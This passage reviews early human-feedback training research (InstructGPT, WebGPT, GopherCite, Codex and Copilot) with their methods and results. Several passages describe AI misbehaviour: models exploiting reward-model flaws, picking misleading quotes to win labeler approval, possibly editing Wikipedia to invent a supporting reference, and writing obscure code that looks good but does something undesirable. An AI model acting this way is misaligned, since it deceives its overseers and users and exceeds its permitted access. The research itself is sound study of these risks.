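All of this took far less computing than training GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days and the supervised model took 4.9, while GPT-3 took 3,640. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does a million billion operations per second.) OpenAI therefore suggested thinking of the process as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis that Zhou and colleagues proposed a year later.

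### What labelers preferred

In the best-known result, labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On customers' prompts, the training helped more than making the model over 100 times larger. Labelers were judging how well a response met a request, and plain GPT-3 more often failed to attempt the right task, so the small model could be preferred without knowing as much as the large one.

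The win rates mentioned earlier, 85 ± 3% against plain GPT-3 and 71 ± 4% against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, are for the largest InstructGPT model. To get the best out of GPT-3, two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompts they could write. The team used one of Almeida's because it earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. The supervised model did better than GPT-3 with this prompt but worse than InstructGPT, so demonstrations and human preferences each brought a further improvement.

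The test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These looked more like unfinished documents, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off at the third. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The choice of prompts therefore does not fully explain InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3.

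### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Labelers also checked for invented content in tasks such as summarization, where a response should contain only information from the prompt. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of those from the InstructGPT models. The charts in OpenAI's announcement also include the supervised model, which invented content in 7.8% of its responses, compared with 17.2% for InstructGPT. Training on demonstrations had greatly reduced the problem, and training on preferences then brought some of it back.

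The labeling instructions may be part of the reason. While collecting training data, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those. Labelers may also have preferred more detailed responses, which leave more room for made-up claims. Schulman told TalkRL that he worried less about random disagreement between raters than about consistent biases, such as people often preferring longer answers.

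The evidence from TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, is also weaker than it first appears. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results they called the improvements in human evaluations "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. They also thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scores overstated the gains. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to hold back rather than confidently state a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

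InstructGPT's toxicity depended on the instructions in the prompt. The researchers had the models complete sentence openings, some of them offensive. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic completions than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when instructed to be toxic it was much more so. One would expect these results from a model that follows instructions better but has not learned to avoid toxic text in general. The supervised model was the least toxic, but labelers liked its completions least, possibly because they were very short or broken.

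InstructGPT showed no improvement in bias. The tests used pairs of sentences that can reveal a stereotype, and counted a model as unbiased if it assigned both sentences the same probability. When InstructGPT was prompted to be respectful, the probabilities it assigned became less equal, which counts as more bias. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in these results. The model seemed to become more certain of its output whether or not the output was stereotypical, so the measure may partly reflect confidence rather than prejudice.

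### Losses on academic tests

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at some things GPT-3 had done well. Without the pretraining term, scores fell on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of capability from training a model to do what people want an "alignment tax". They worried that a large loss would give developers a reason to prefer models without such training.

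Raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to the supervised model lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Mixing in pretraining text worked better. It reduced the score declines on every test and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, with little effect on labelers' preferences. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The researchers also noted that training on web text may reinforce bad behavior that the text contains.

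InstructGPT could also follow kinds of requests that were rare in its training data. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, much as it had done with the moon landing, while InstructGPT wrote a story about the frog. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code. However, the researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often such requests succeeded. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

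### Remaining faults

InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers thought the training data contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

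It also hedged when a plain answer was available. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were the cause. They had told labelers to reward humility about what is known, so labelers may have favored responses that hedged, and the reward model then learned to score such responses highly. InstructGPT also struggled with requests that set several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

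The researchers thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. This was partly deliberate. During training, labelers were supposed to put helpfulness first even if a user asked for something harmful, because teaching a model to refuse raised questions that the team left for later. Text that would be harmful in a public chatbot might be useful for training a filter against such text, and a model that learned to refuse might also refuse innocent requests. To limit harm in the meantime, OpenAI reviewed customers' applications, filtered content and watched for misuse.

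### Whose preferences?

Jan Leike told Axios on the day of the announcement that getting to what humans want meant getting "humans in the system." OpenAI's labelers were a small group, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the nineteen who answered an anonymous survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three-quarters were under 35. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person label each comparison, so it usually could not tell from the data where other labelers would have chosen differently.

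The labelers' judgments also reflected the views of the researchers, who wrote the instructions, settled difficult cases in the chat room, and had selected labelers partly for agreeing with them. Customers influenced the result through their prompts. They were an unusual group too, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list whose first members came through its own employees. A customer's interests can also conflict with those of the people who use its product. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible.

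The researchers acknowledged these limits and claimed only to have shown that the method could fit a model to one group's preferences for one use. The tests with new labelers support a slightly broader claim, since those labelers had not taken the screening test. But the new labelers came from the same two suppliers, so the tests can't show what people with very different backgrounds would have preferred. The researchers also doubted that averaging labelers' preferences was always the right aim. When text especially affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to labelers from that group.

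### Which API models used reinforcement learning?

The InstructGPT models that became the default on the API in January 2022 differed from those in the paper. OpenAI explained in a footnote to its announcement that it had trained them on the same human feedback using a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe later.

OpenAI's model documentation eventually listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under a method called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had given the top rating of 7 out of 7. Human judgements determine what the model imitates, but this stage uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. Only text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO against a reward model, roughly as in the InstructGPT paper.

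| Model | Release | Further training of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | Supervised, on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated model responses (FeedME) |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | FeedME, starting from a newer base model that had also learned from code |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | Reinforcement learning with PPO and a reward model |

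Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles* gives the release date of text-davinci-003 and credits Scale AI with providing the human feedback. ChatGPT followed two days later. For about ten months, then, OpenAI's default instruct models were trained with supervised learning, although many people thought they were trained with RLHF. At least one outside researcher made this mistake in a published analysis of text-davinci-002 and later had to correct it.

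The two methods differ but overlap. The top-rated responses used for FeedME came from all of OpenAI's models, so text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 may have imitated some text from models trained with PPO. Both also learned from human judgements, unlike the 2021 beta model. Still, the 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 applies to the models in the paper and does not directly measure what customers got in January 2022. Comparisons between the API models cannot replace the paper's experiments, because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differed from text-davinci-001 in their base model as well as in their later training.

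All four models were built for the completion interface, in which a customer sends one block of text and gets a continuation. OpenAI later scheduled their retirement for 4 January 2024 and named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement.

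## What did a web-browsing model show about human feedback?

InstructGPT's labelers could usually tell whether a response did what a customer had asked, but it is harder to tell whether a response's facts are right, especially for a labeler who doesn't know the subject. While OpenAI was developing InstructGPT, a partly overlapping team there built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and cites passages from the pages it finds. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained the model to write paragraph-length answers on almost any subject, using feedback from people who often knew little about the subject.

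### World of Bits and trivia questions

OpenAI had tried to build a web-browsing agent years earlier, in a project called World of Bits. John Schulman, one of WebGPT's four joint leaders, told TalkRL that the idea was to give the agent an instruction, such as finding the address of a building, and have it work from the pixels on the screen. This didn't work well, and OpenAI dropped the project for a few years. GPT-3 made the idea practical because most of the information on a web page is text, which a program can extract and pass to a language model. A text-based agent still mostly couldn't use sites that depend on images or JavaScript.

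The team also had two newer motives. GPT-3 often stated falsehoods, and looking things up seemed a promising remedy. The researchers were also curious whether a language model could carry out a task with many steps. Schulman pointed out that the web has plenty of essays and conversations but little text showing someone work through such a task.

The first version answered questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Schulman recalled that web search improved accuracy fairly easily, so the team moved on to questions that need long answers. Nakano and colleagues later tested the finished system on TriviaQA. GPT-3 fine-tuned on 256 trivia questions got 58.7% right by itself and 69.5% when it was also given what WebGPT had written. The gain was larger, from 39.0% to 52.4%, on questions that didn't overlap with the dataset's training questions or their answers.

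For long answers, the researchers used ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of anything from science to current events.

### How the browser worked

WebGPT's browser is text-only. At each step, the model receives a summary with the question, the passages it has quoted so far, its past actions, part of the current page, and the number of actions it has left. It replies with one command, which the browser carries out before writing a new summary. The model has no other memory of earlier steps.

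| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Click | Opens a link on the current page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where a given text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write an answer or to skip the question |

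Nakano and colleagues illustrated this with the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" The model searched for "how to train crows to bring you gifts" and opened "Gifts From Crows," a page on a bird-watching blog. It quoted the page's statement that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans, then returned to the search results. By then it had used four of its 100 actions and could open another result, such as a page on making friends with crows.

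Once the model stops browsing, it gets a new prompt containing only the question and the saved quotes, and it writes its answer from these. In the paper's example, the question was why society treats certain words as bad, and the model had saved five passages from three websites. Its answer explained that there is no single reason because each word has its own history, and that such words tend to relate to subjects people avoid in public. A bracketed number after each point referred to a saved passage. Anyone could check the points against the passages in a minute or so without knowing the subject. They could also see that every passage cited in the text came from the same public radio page, although the list of references looked more varied.

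To guard against copying, the researchers removed Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora from the search results, and the browser returned an error message for any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or a reference answer.

### Collecting the feedback

GPT-3 could not use this browser without training because it had never seen the commands. The researchers built a graphical version with nearly the same information and actions, and recorded contractors using it to answer questions. Each of these demonstrations included the searches, clicks and quotes as well as the final answer. For the comparisons, labelers saw each answer with its references.

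The team collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each on average, and 21,548 comparisons, which took about 10 minutes each. That comes to roughly 1,550 hours of browsing and 3,600 hours of judging. The 56 contractors were mostly university graduates, and five of them provided about half the data. The researchers paid them by the hour, so they had no financial incentive to rush.

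The comparisons appear to have been worth collecting. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by only about 0.4.

### Best-of-n sampling

Nakano and colleagues used four methods. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. Next they trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons, keeping the rest for evaluation. They used its scores in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, as in InstructGPT, except that an episode covered the browsing as well as the answer. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires no further training of the language model, but answering takes much more computation. In the best-of-64 version, the model researched each question 64 times, with up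 to 100 actions each time.

Best-of-n sampling improved answers more than reinforcement learning did. Labelers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time, and preferred those of the model trained with reinforcement learning 58% of the time. These results are leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward model's scale, which works like InstructGPT's. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-n sampling alone.

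The researchers gave several possible explanations. Search results are unpredictable, and a system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more websites and choose among its answers after seeing what it found. The reward model had also trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n sampling, so its scores may have been less reliable for answers produced by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's output less varied, which reduces the benefit of taking many samples. Finally, careful tuning of the imitation model had already closed much of its original gap with the reinforcement learning model.

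Like reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling can exploit the reward model's flaws, since the winner of 64 attempts may be an answer that the reward model overrates. To check for this, the researchers trained a second reward model on separate data. For a question $q$, they estimated

$$R_n(q) = E_{A_1,\dots,A_n}\Big[R^{\mathrm{val}}\big(\underset{a\in\{A_1,\dots,A_n\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\, R^{\mathrm{train}}(a\mid q)\;\big|\; q\big)\Big]$$

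where $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the model's answers. The original reward model, $R^{\mathrm{train}}$, picks the winner, and the second one, $R^{\mathrm{val}}$, scores it. Generating $n$ new answers for every estimate would be wasteful, so the researchers instead generated a larger set of $N$ answers and sorted them by the original model's score, from lowest, $S_1$, to highest, $S_N$. The average over every possible choice of $n$ answers from this set is then

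$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R^{\mathrm{val}}(S_i\mid q)$$

With four answers and $n=2$, for example, there are six pairs. The top answer is the better one in three pairs, the second in two, the third in one, and the last in none, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. These estimates matched labelers' actual preferences well for up to 64 answers. The researchers expected the estimates to be too high for much larger numbers of answers, because selection can favor answers that even the second reward model overrates.

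The success of best-of-n sampling suggests that much of the benefit of human feedback came from the comparisons and the reward model, and that reinforcement learning was only one way to get it.

### How good were the answers?

Labelers preferred the answers of the largest WebGPT model, with best-of-64 sampling, to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as evidence that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates people would not normally be expected to beat them. They acknowledged that such a model might still do so by being more consistent than the people it copies. WebGPT also had 64 attempts at each answer in this comparison, while the demonstrators had one.

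The same model's answers beat the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations, which Reddit answers usually lack, and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. An earlier system from another group, which used much less computing power, had won only 23% of such comparisons.

The researchers considered the Reddit result less meaningful, even though the number is more impressive. Many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers. The top Reddit answer to the question about bad words, for example, just recommended a podcast. The new contractors also had to check facts without references, and some may have recognized the difference in style.

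TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, was harder. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. GPT-3 could avoid falsehoods with a prompt that encouraged caution, but it replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which counts as true but uninformative. WebGPT almost always tried to answer. The comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect because people scored WebGPT's answers and an automatic measure scored GPT-3's. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left about 3% of them empty, and the empty answers counted as true.

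When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT began by explaining that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry. But when asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Such errors often came from unreliable sources. On ordinary ELI5 questions, its mistakes more often came from paraphrasing or combining sources incorrectly.

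WebGPT could also mislead people who already held a false belief. Nakano and colleagues tested this by asking about twenty conspiracy theories and misconceptions, wording each question in a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming way. An affirming question assumed the belief was true, as in "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" These questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the test was too small to be sure. In the body of the paper, the researchers wrote that WebGPT usually accepts the assumptions in a question. That seems too strong, because the models in this test rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the larger models rejected them more often than the smaller ones.

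### Citations made unfamiliar subjects easier to judge

To judge an unsourced answer about Roman history, a labeler has to know the subject or research it. Research takes time, and two labelers may consult different sources and disagree. WebGPT's labelers had a more limited job. They were instructed to decide whether each claim was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. Schulman told TalkRL that the labelers didn't necessarily know anything about the topics and that the work would have been really hard without citations.

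Labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues reported similar figures for summaries, although the two projects may have counted agreement differently. The similarity makes sense, because checking an answer against quoted passages is much like checking a summary against the original text. However, Nakano and colleagues did not have labelers make the same comparisons without citations, so their results can't show how much the citations helped. The closest evidence is that labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot, which led the researchers to give up on directly testing whether WebGPT hallucinates less than GPT-3.

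Citations replaced one difficult judgement with another, because people still had to decide which sources to trust. The researchers wrote rules for this but did not expect everyone to accept them. In its announcement, OpenAI listed other questions without obvious answers, such as which claims need no support and how to weigh accuracy against coherence. OpenAI doubted that the model had learned much of this nuance.

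### A long comparison produced very little data

The full procedure for comparing two answers was long. A labeler read the first answer, rated the trustworthiness of its references, marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was, and then did the same for the second answer. The labeler then gave separate ratings for unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and finally chose the better answer overall on a five-point scale.

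Training used only that last choice. The researchers merged "much better" with "better", so each comparison that wasn't a tie provided one bit of information. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. Schulman called this "one frustrating finding", which had also come up in other projects. He said that simply asking which response is better "seems kind of dumb" but had been hard to beat.

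He also recalled that a comparison might have taken half an hour, while the paper gives an average of about ten minutes. Both could be right, because for most of the project labelers had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they could skip everything but the final choice, so a full comparison probably took much longer than the average.

The extra steps may still have been useful. Nakano and colleagues designed the procedure to make the final choice less noisy, and someone who has just checked every claim probably chooses more carefully. But they didn't test whether labelers who skipped the steps made worse choices, so much of the work may have been wasted.

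Schulman thought it should be possible to learn more from each labeler, for example by having people write critiques or edit the responses. The labelers' instructions had also grown with every awkward case until they were "pretty unwieldy", and he was interested in ways of dividing the task, such as the separate rules that DeepMind's Sparrow used.

### Questions led to conversation

WebGPT took one question and gave one answer, so it could not ask what the person meant, and the person could not ask for more detail. The researchers saw this limitation when they had the model answer "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty of the answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. In a conversation, an assistant could have asked which kind of wedding the person had in mind, or the person could have corrected it afterwards.

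Labelers also had to interpret ambiguous questions. In the Reddit comparison, they had instructions to choose the most likely meaning, so two labelers could disagree about an answer because they had understood the question differently.

In his interview with Patel, Schulman said that question answering naturally suits a chat format, because people always want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask for clarification. He said it was clear after the first version of WebGPT that the next one should be conversational. His team began working on a chat assistant that could also browse, although the team later put less emphasis on browsing.

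Schulman recalled this after ChatGPT's success. The 2021 paper suggested several directions for research, including adversarial questions and simpler tasks for labelers, but not conversation. His reason also differs from his claim that people find a chat easier to judge than a text completion, because a conversation can be more useful to the person asking even if it is no easier for a labeler to evaluate.

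### GopherCite: one quote for each answer

DeepMind had been working on a similar system, GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They trained it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google rather than choosing its own searches, reads long stretches of the resulting pages, and gives an answer with one quote. While the model writes the quote, the software allows only text that appears word for word in the source, so the model can't invent the quote.

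Menick and colleagues got their demonstrations from Gopher rather than paying people to write them. They prompted it with a few examples to generate tens of thousands of candidate answers, and raters selected the good ones. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation, and whether its quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers. The reward model was trained on 33,242 rated pairs. Unlike WebGPT's final reward model, it learned to predict some of the separate ratings as well as the overall choice.

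The table below shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. They judged answers to 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly short factual questions, and 121 from ELI5, so the margins of error are about six to eight percentage points.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
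| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (64 answers) | 66.9% (16 answers) |

As with WebGPT, choosing among many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. On ELI5, however, using both gave the best results. Menick and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, which hurt performance on the short questions, and that the reinforcement learning training had favored ELI5.

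Raters preferred GopherCite's ELI5 answers to those from Reddit 42.9% of the time. This can't be compared directly with WebGPT's 69%, because DeepMind used only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, and those answers were better than average.

GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if the reward model's score for its best answer was too low. When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, the share of plausible and supported answers rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5. DeepMind (2022) considered this ability a core contribution. This additional use of human feedback needs no comparisons beyond those already collected for training.

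### A cited answer can still mislead

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported. Across TruthfulQA, they found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. Plain Gopher, with a suitable prompt, gave true answers 31.0% of the time, though its answers were less informative.

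Raters' comments suggested that they knew these claims weren't literally true, but their instructions had not covered slogans and fiction. Better instructions might have prevented some of the errors. But Menick and colleagues saw a deeper problem in requiring a quote for everything. It is hard to find a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, because nobody needs to write one. A model could then quote the slogan to support the false answer but would have no quote to support the true one.

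WebGPT may have scored much higher on the same test partly because its labelers rated the trustworthiness of references, while GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned. This explanation is uncertain because the two teams used different models and scoring procedures.

A more serious objection is that a model trained to satisfy labelers learns to find quotes that convince them but may not reflect the evidence as a whole. For example, it might cite a study without mentioning several others that failed to replicate it. Every quote could be genuine, and a labeler who looked only at the quotes would approve. Nakano and colleagues raised this objection to their own method and saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to go along with a question's assumptions. They expected the problem to get worse as models became more capable. Users may be misled too, because citations make an answer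 look authoritative even when it contains basic errors.

Menick and colleagues argued that allowing only trusted sources would not fully solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list of approved sources would cover every subject. Both teams hoped to use debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the first model's claim. The second model could expose the missing replications. Debate could also help with claims that no short quote can establish, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. That claim would stand if the second model failed to find a counterexample. Statistical claims about a large number of documents would need a stronger method.

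Neither team tested debate in these papers, so it was still only a proposal for answering the objection. Debate would also leave another problem unsolved. Menick and colleagues noted that their training rewards a model for giving an answer that agrees with its quote, but does not ensure that the model gave the answer because of the quote.

### From reading pages to filling in forms

WebGPT could send searches to Bing and follow existing links, but it could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues explained that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably encourage this once the model had done it by chance, even if no human demonstrator had. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low, but argued that developers of more capable models should meet a higher standard of proof before giving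 them access to the web, even during training.

ChatGPT's browser no longer has this restriction. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser can navigate public websites, as WebGPT did, and also enter information in supported fields. It pauses when it needs more information or confirmation, so the user can clear up ambiguities where WebGPT would have had to guess.

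## What did coding add to human feedback training?

WebGPT's labelers needed about ten minutes to compare two answers, even with the sources in front of them. When the answer is code, a computer can do part of the checking. A programmer who asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers can run it on a few lists and check the totals. OpenAI used checks like these to evaluate Codex, a family of GPT models further trained on public code and introduced in July 2021.

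### Scoring code by running it

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described how OpenAI built Codex. They took Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. They then trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters to predict the next token in these files, as base models do. Starting from GPT-3 sped up training but, to the researchers' surprise, didn't improve the finished models. They thought the collection of code might be large enough for a model to learn what it needed from scratch.

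For the evaluation, the researchers wrote 164 programming problems, called HumanEval. They wrote new problems because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result on an average of 7.7 unit tests, each checking the output for a particular input. One problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Its docstring includes the example that 5, 8, 7, 1 should produce 12, which shows that positions count from zero. The researchers ran the generated programs in an isolated environment in case any were harmful.

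Earlier evaluations often scored generated code by its overlap with a reference solution, as BLEU does for translations. But two programs can do the same job with almost no lines in common, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's incorrect programs often got higher BLEU scores than its correct ones.

They reported results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, they generated n programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

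$$\mathrm{pass@}k = E_{\mathrm{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k programs that contain only failures, and $E$ is the average over problems. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, 21 include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. A simpler calculation, $1-(1-0.3)^5$, gives 0.83. This method's results are too low on average because it treats the observed 30% as the model's exact success rate. Chen and colleagues used 200 programs per problem.

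The table shows how the 12-billion-parameter models did. Codex-S is a version of Codex with additional supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Attempts | Choice of program | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | None | 0% |
| Codex | 1 | None | 28.8% |
| Codex-S | 1 | None | 37.7% |
| Codex-S | 100 | The one with the most probable tokens on average | 44.5% |
| Codex-S | 100 | One that passes the tests, if any does | 77.5% |

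The last two rows use the same model and the same number of attempts. Codex-S could write a correct program for more than three-quarters of the problems, but its own probabilities were a poor guide to which one was correct. Choosing by unit tests is a form of best-of-n sampling with a nearly perfect judge, whereas WebGPT had to rely on a reward model's predictions. The 77.5% indicates what better feedback could achieve, but programmers using Codex to finish a half-written function usually had no such tests and so did not get this result.

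Tests also provided demonstrations for Codex-S without any labelers. The researchers collected about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview practice sites. They got about 40,000 more by running the automated tests of open-source projects and recording each function's inputs and outputs. Codex then tried each problem 100 times. If no attempt passed, the researchers assumed that the problem was ambiguous or too hard and removed it. The remaining demonstrations were code that programmers had written for other purposes and that automated checks had shown could answer a clear request.

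Codex did badly at longer instructions. When the researchers built docstrings by chaining simple steps, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character, each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. They expected a strong student who had finished an introductory course to solve more problems than Codex, even though the student would have read far less code.

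### Continuing the user's mistakes

Codex had the same problem as GPT-3 because it had learned to continue text. A programmer whose file contains a bug wants correct code next, but a file with one bug is more likely than average to contain another. To measure the effect of earlier bugs, Chen and colleagues put three solved problems in the prompt before a new one. In some prompts the three solutions were correct, and in others they had subtle bugs, such as starting a count from the wrong number. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the difference was larger for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

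The researchers called this misalignment, which they defined as a model failing to do what the user wants even though it can do it and can recognize that the user wants it. They thought any confusion caused by the buggy prompts was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and the bugs were of common kinds. Their evidence that the model could recognize what the user wanted is weaker, because they assumed, without testing it, that Codex could easily learn to detect an instruction to write correct code.

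They suggested several remedies, including RLHF. Demonstrations seemed less promising because most people find it very hard to write code without bugs. Labelers could instead judge whether Codex's output was correct and helpful, with help from automated tests and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program against a specification. The researchers explained that labelers might need this help because a highly capable model trained on users' approval could write obscure code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something undesirable.

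### Feedback from programmers at work

By then Codex was already getting another kind of human feedback through GitHub Copilot, which used a version of it to suggest code while a programmer typed. Copilot recorded whether the programmer accepted each suggestion. A labeler has to work out what a stranger meant by a prompt, but a programmer using Copilot knows what the code is for and gives feedback in the course of ordinary work.

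To find out what acceptance reveals, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users with about four weeks of records from their editors. (This is Albert Ziegler of GitHub, not the Ziegler who worked on GPT-2.) The averages per user were:

| What happened to suggestions | Number |
|---|---|
| Shown to the user | 1,872 |
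| Accepted | 504 |
| Accepted, and at least mostly unchanged ten minutes later | 382 |
| Accepted, and completely unchanged ten minutes later | 241 |

Users accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw, and within ten minutes they had edited or deleted over half of those. Of all the measures the GitHub researchers tried, the acceptance rate best predicted how productive users felt. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had no correlation with how productive they felt. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that a rough draft worth editing can help more than a perfect line that only saves a few keystrokes.

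Even the acceptance rate was a weak predictor of perceived productivity, with a correlation of 0.24, accounting for about 6% of the variation between users. Acceptance also depends on things other than the suggestion. Users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours, and people accepted a smaller share when they worked outside their own usual times. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reports that the acceptance rate rises as people gain experience with Copilot, and interprets this as a sign of growing trust. But the average could also rise because people who dislike the suggestions stop using the tool.

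Later studies found similar rates. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that more than 400 developers at ZoomInfo accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines, and that 72% were satisfied with the tool. Rejections are harder to interpret because they are recorded the same way whatever the reason. *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (2023) reports that reasons for not using generated code include worries that it contains defects, does not match a project's style, or is hard to understand.

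People can also feel more productive without being more productive. In an experiment by GitHub with 95 people, those using Copilot finished a task 55% faster. An earlier experiment with 25 people found no significant effect on completion times, although the participants liked the tool. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) points out that researchers still have no agreed standard for measuring the productivity of people who use these tools.

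Ziegler and colleagues compared using Copilot to talking with a chatbot, with the existing code as the user's message, the suggestion as the reply, and the programmer's edits as part of the next message. They based the comparison on comments that users had posted online and left testing it to future research. The edits contain much more information than an acceptance and resemble the edited responses that Schulman wanted to collect from labelers. However, the file doesn't show whether a programmer changed a line because it was wrong or because the plan had changed.

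### How coding reached the chat assistant

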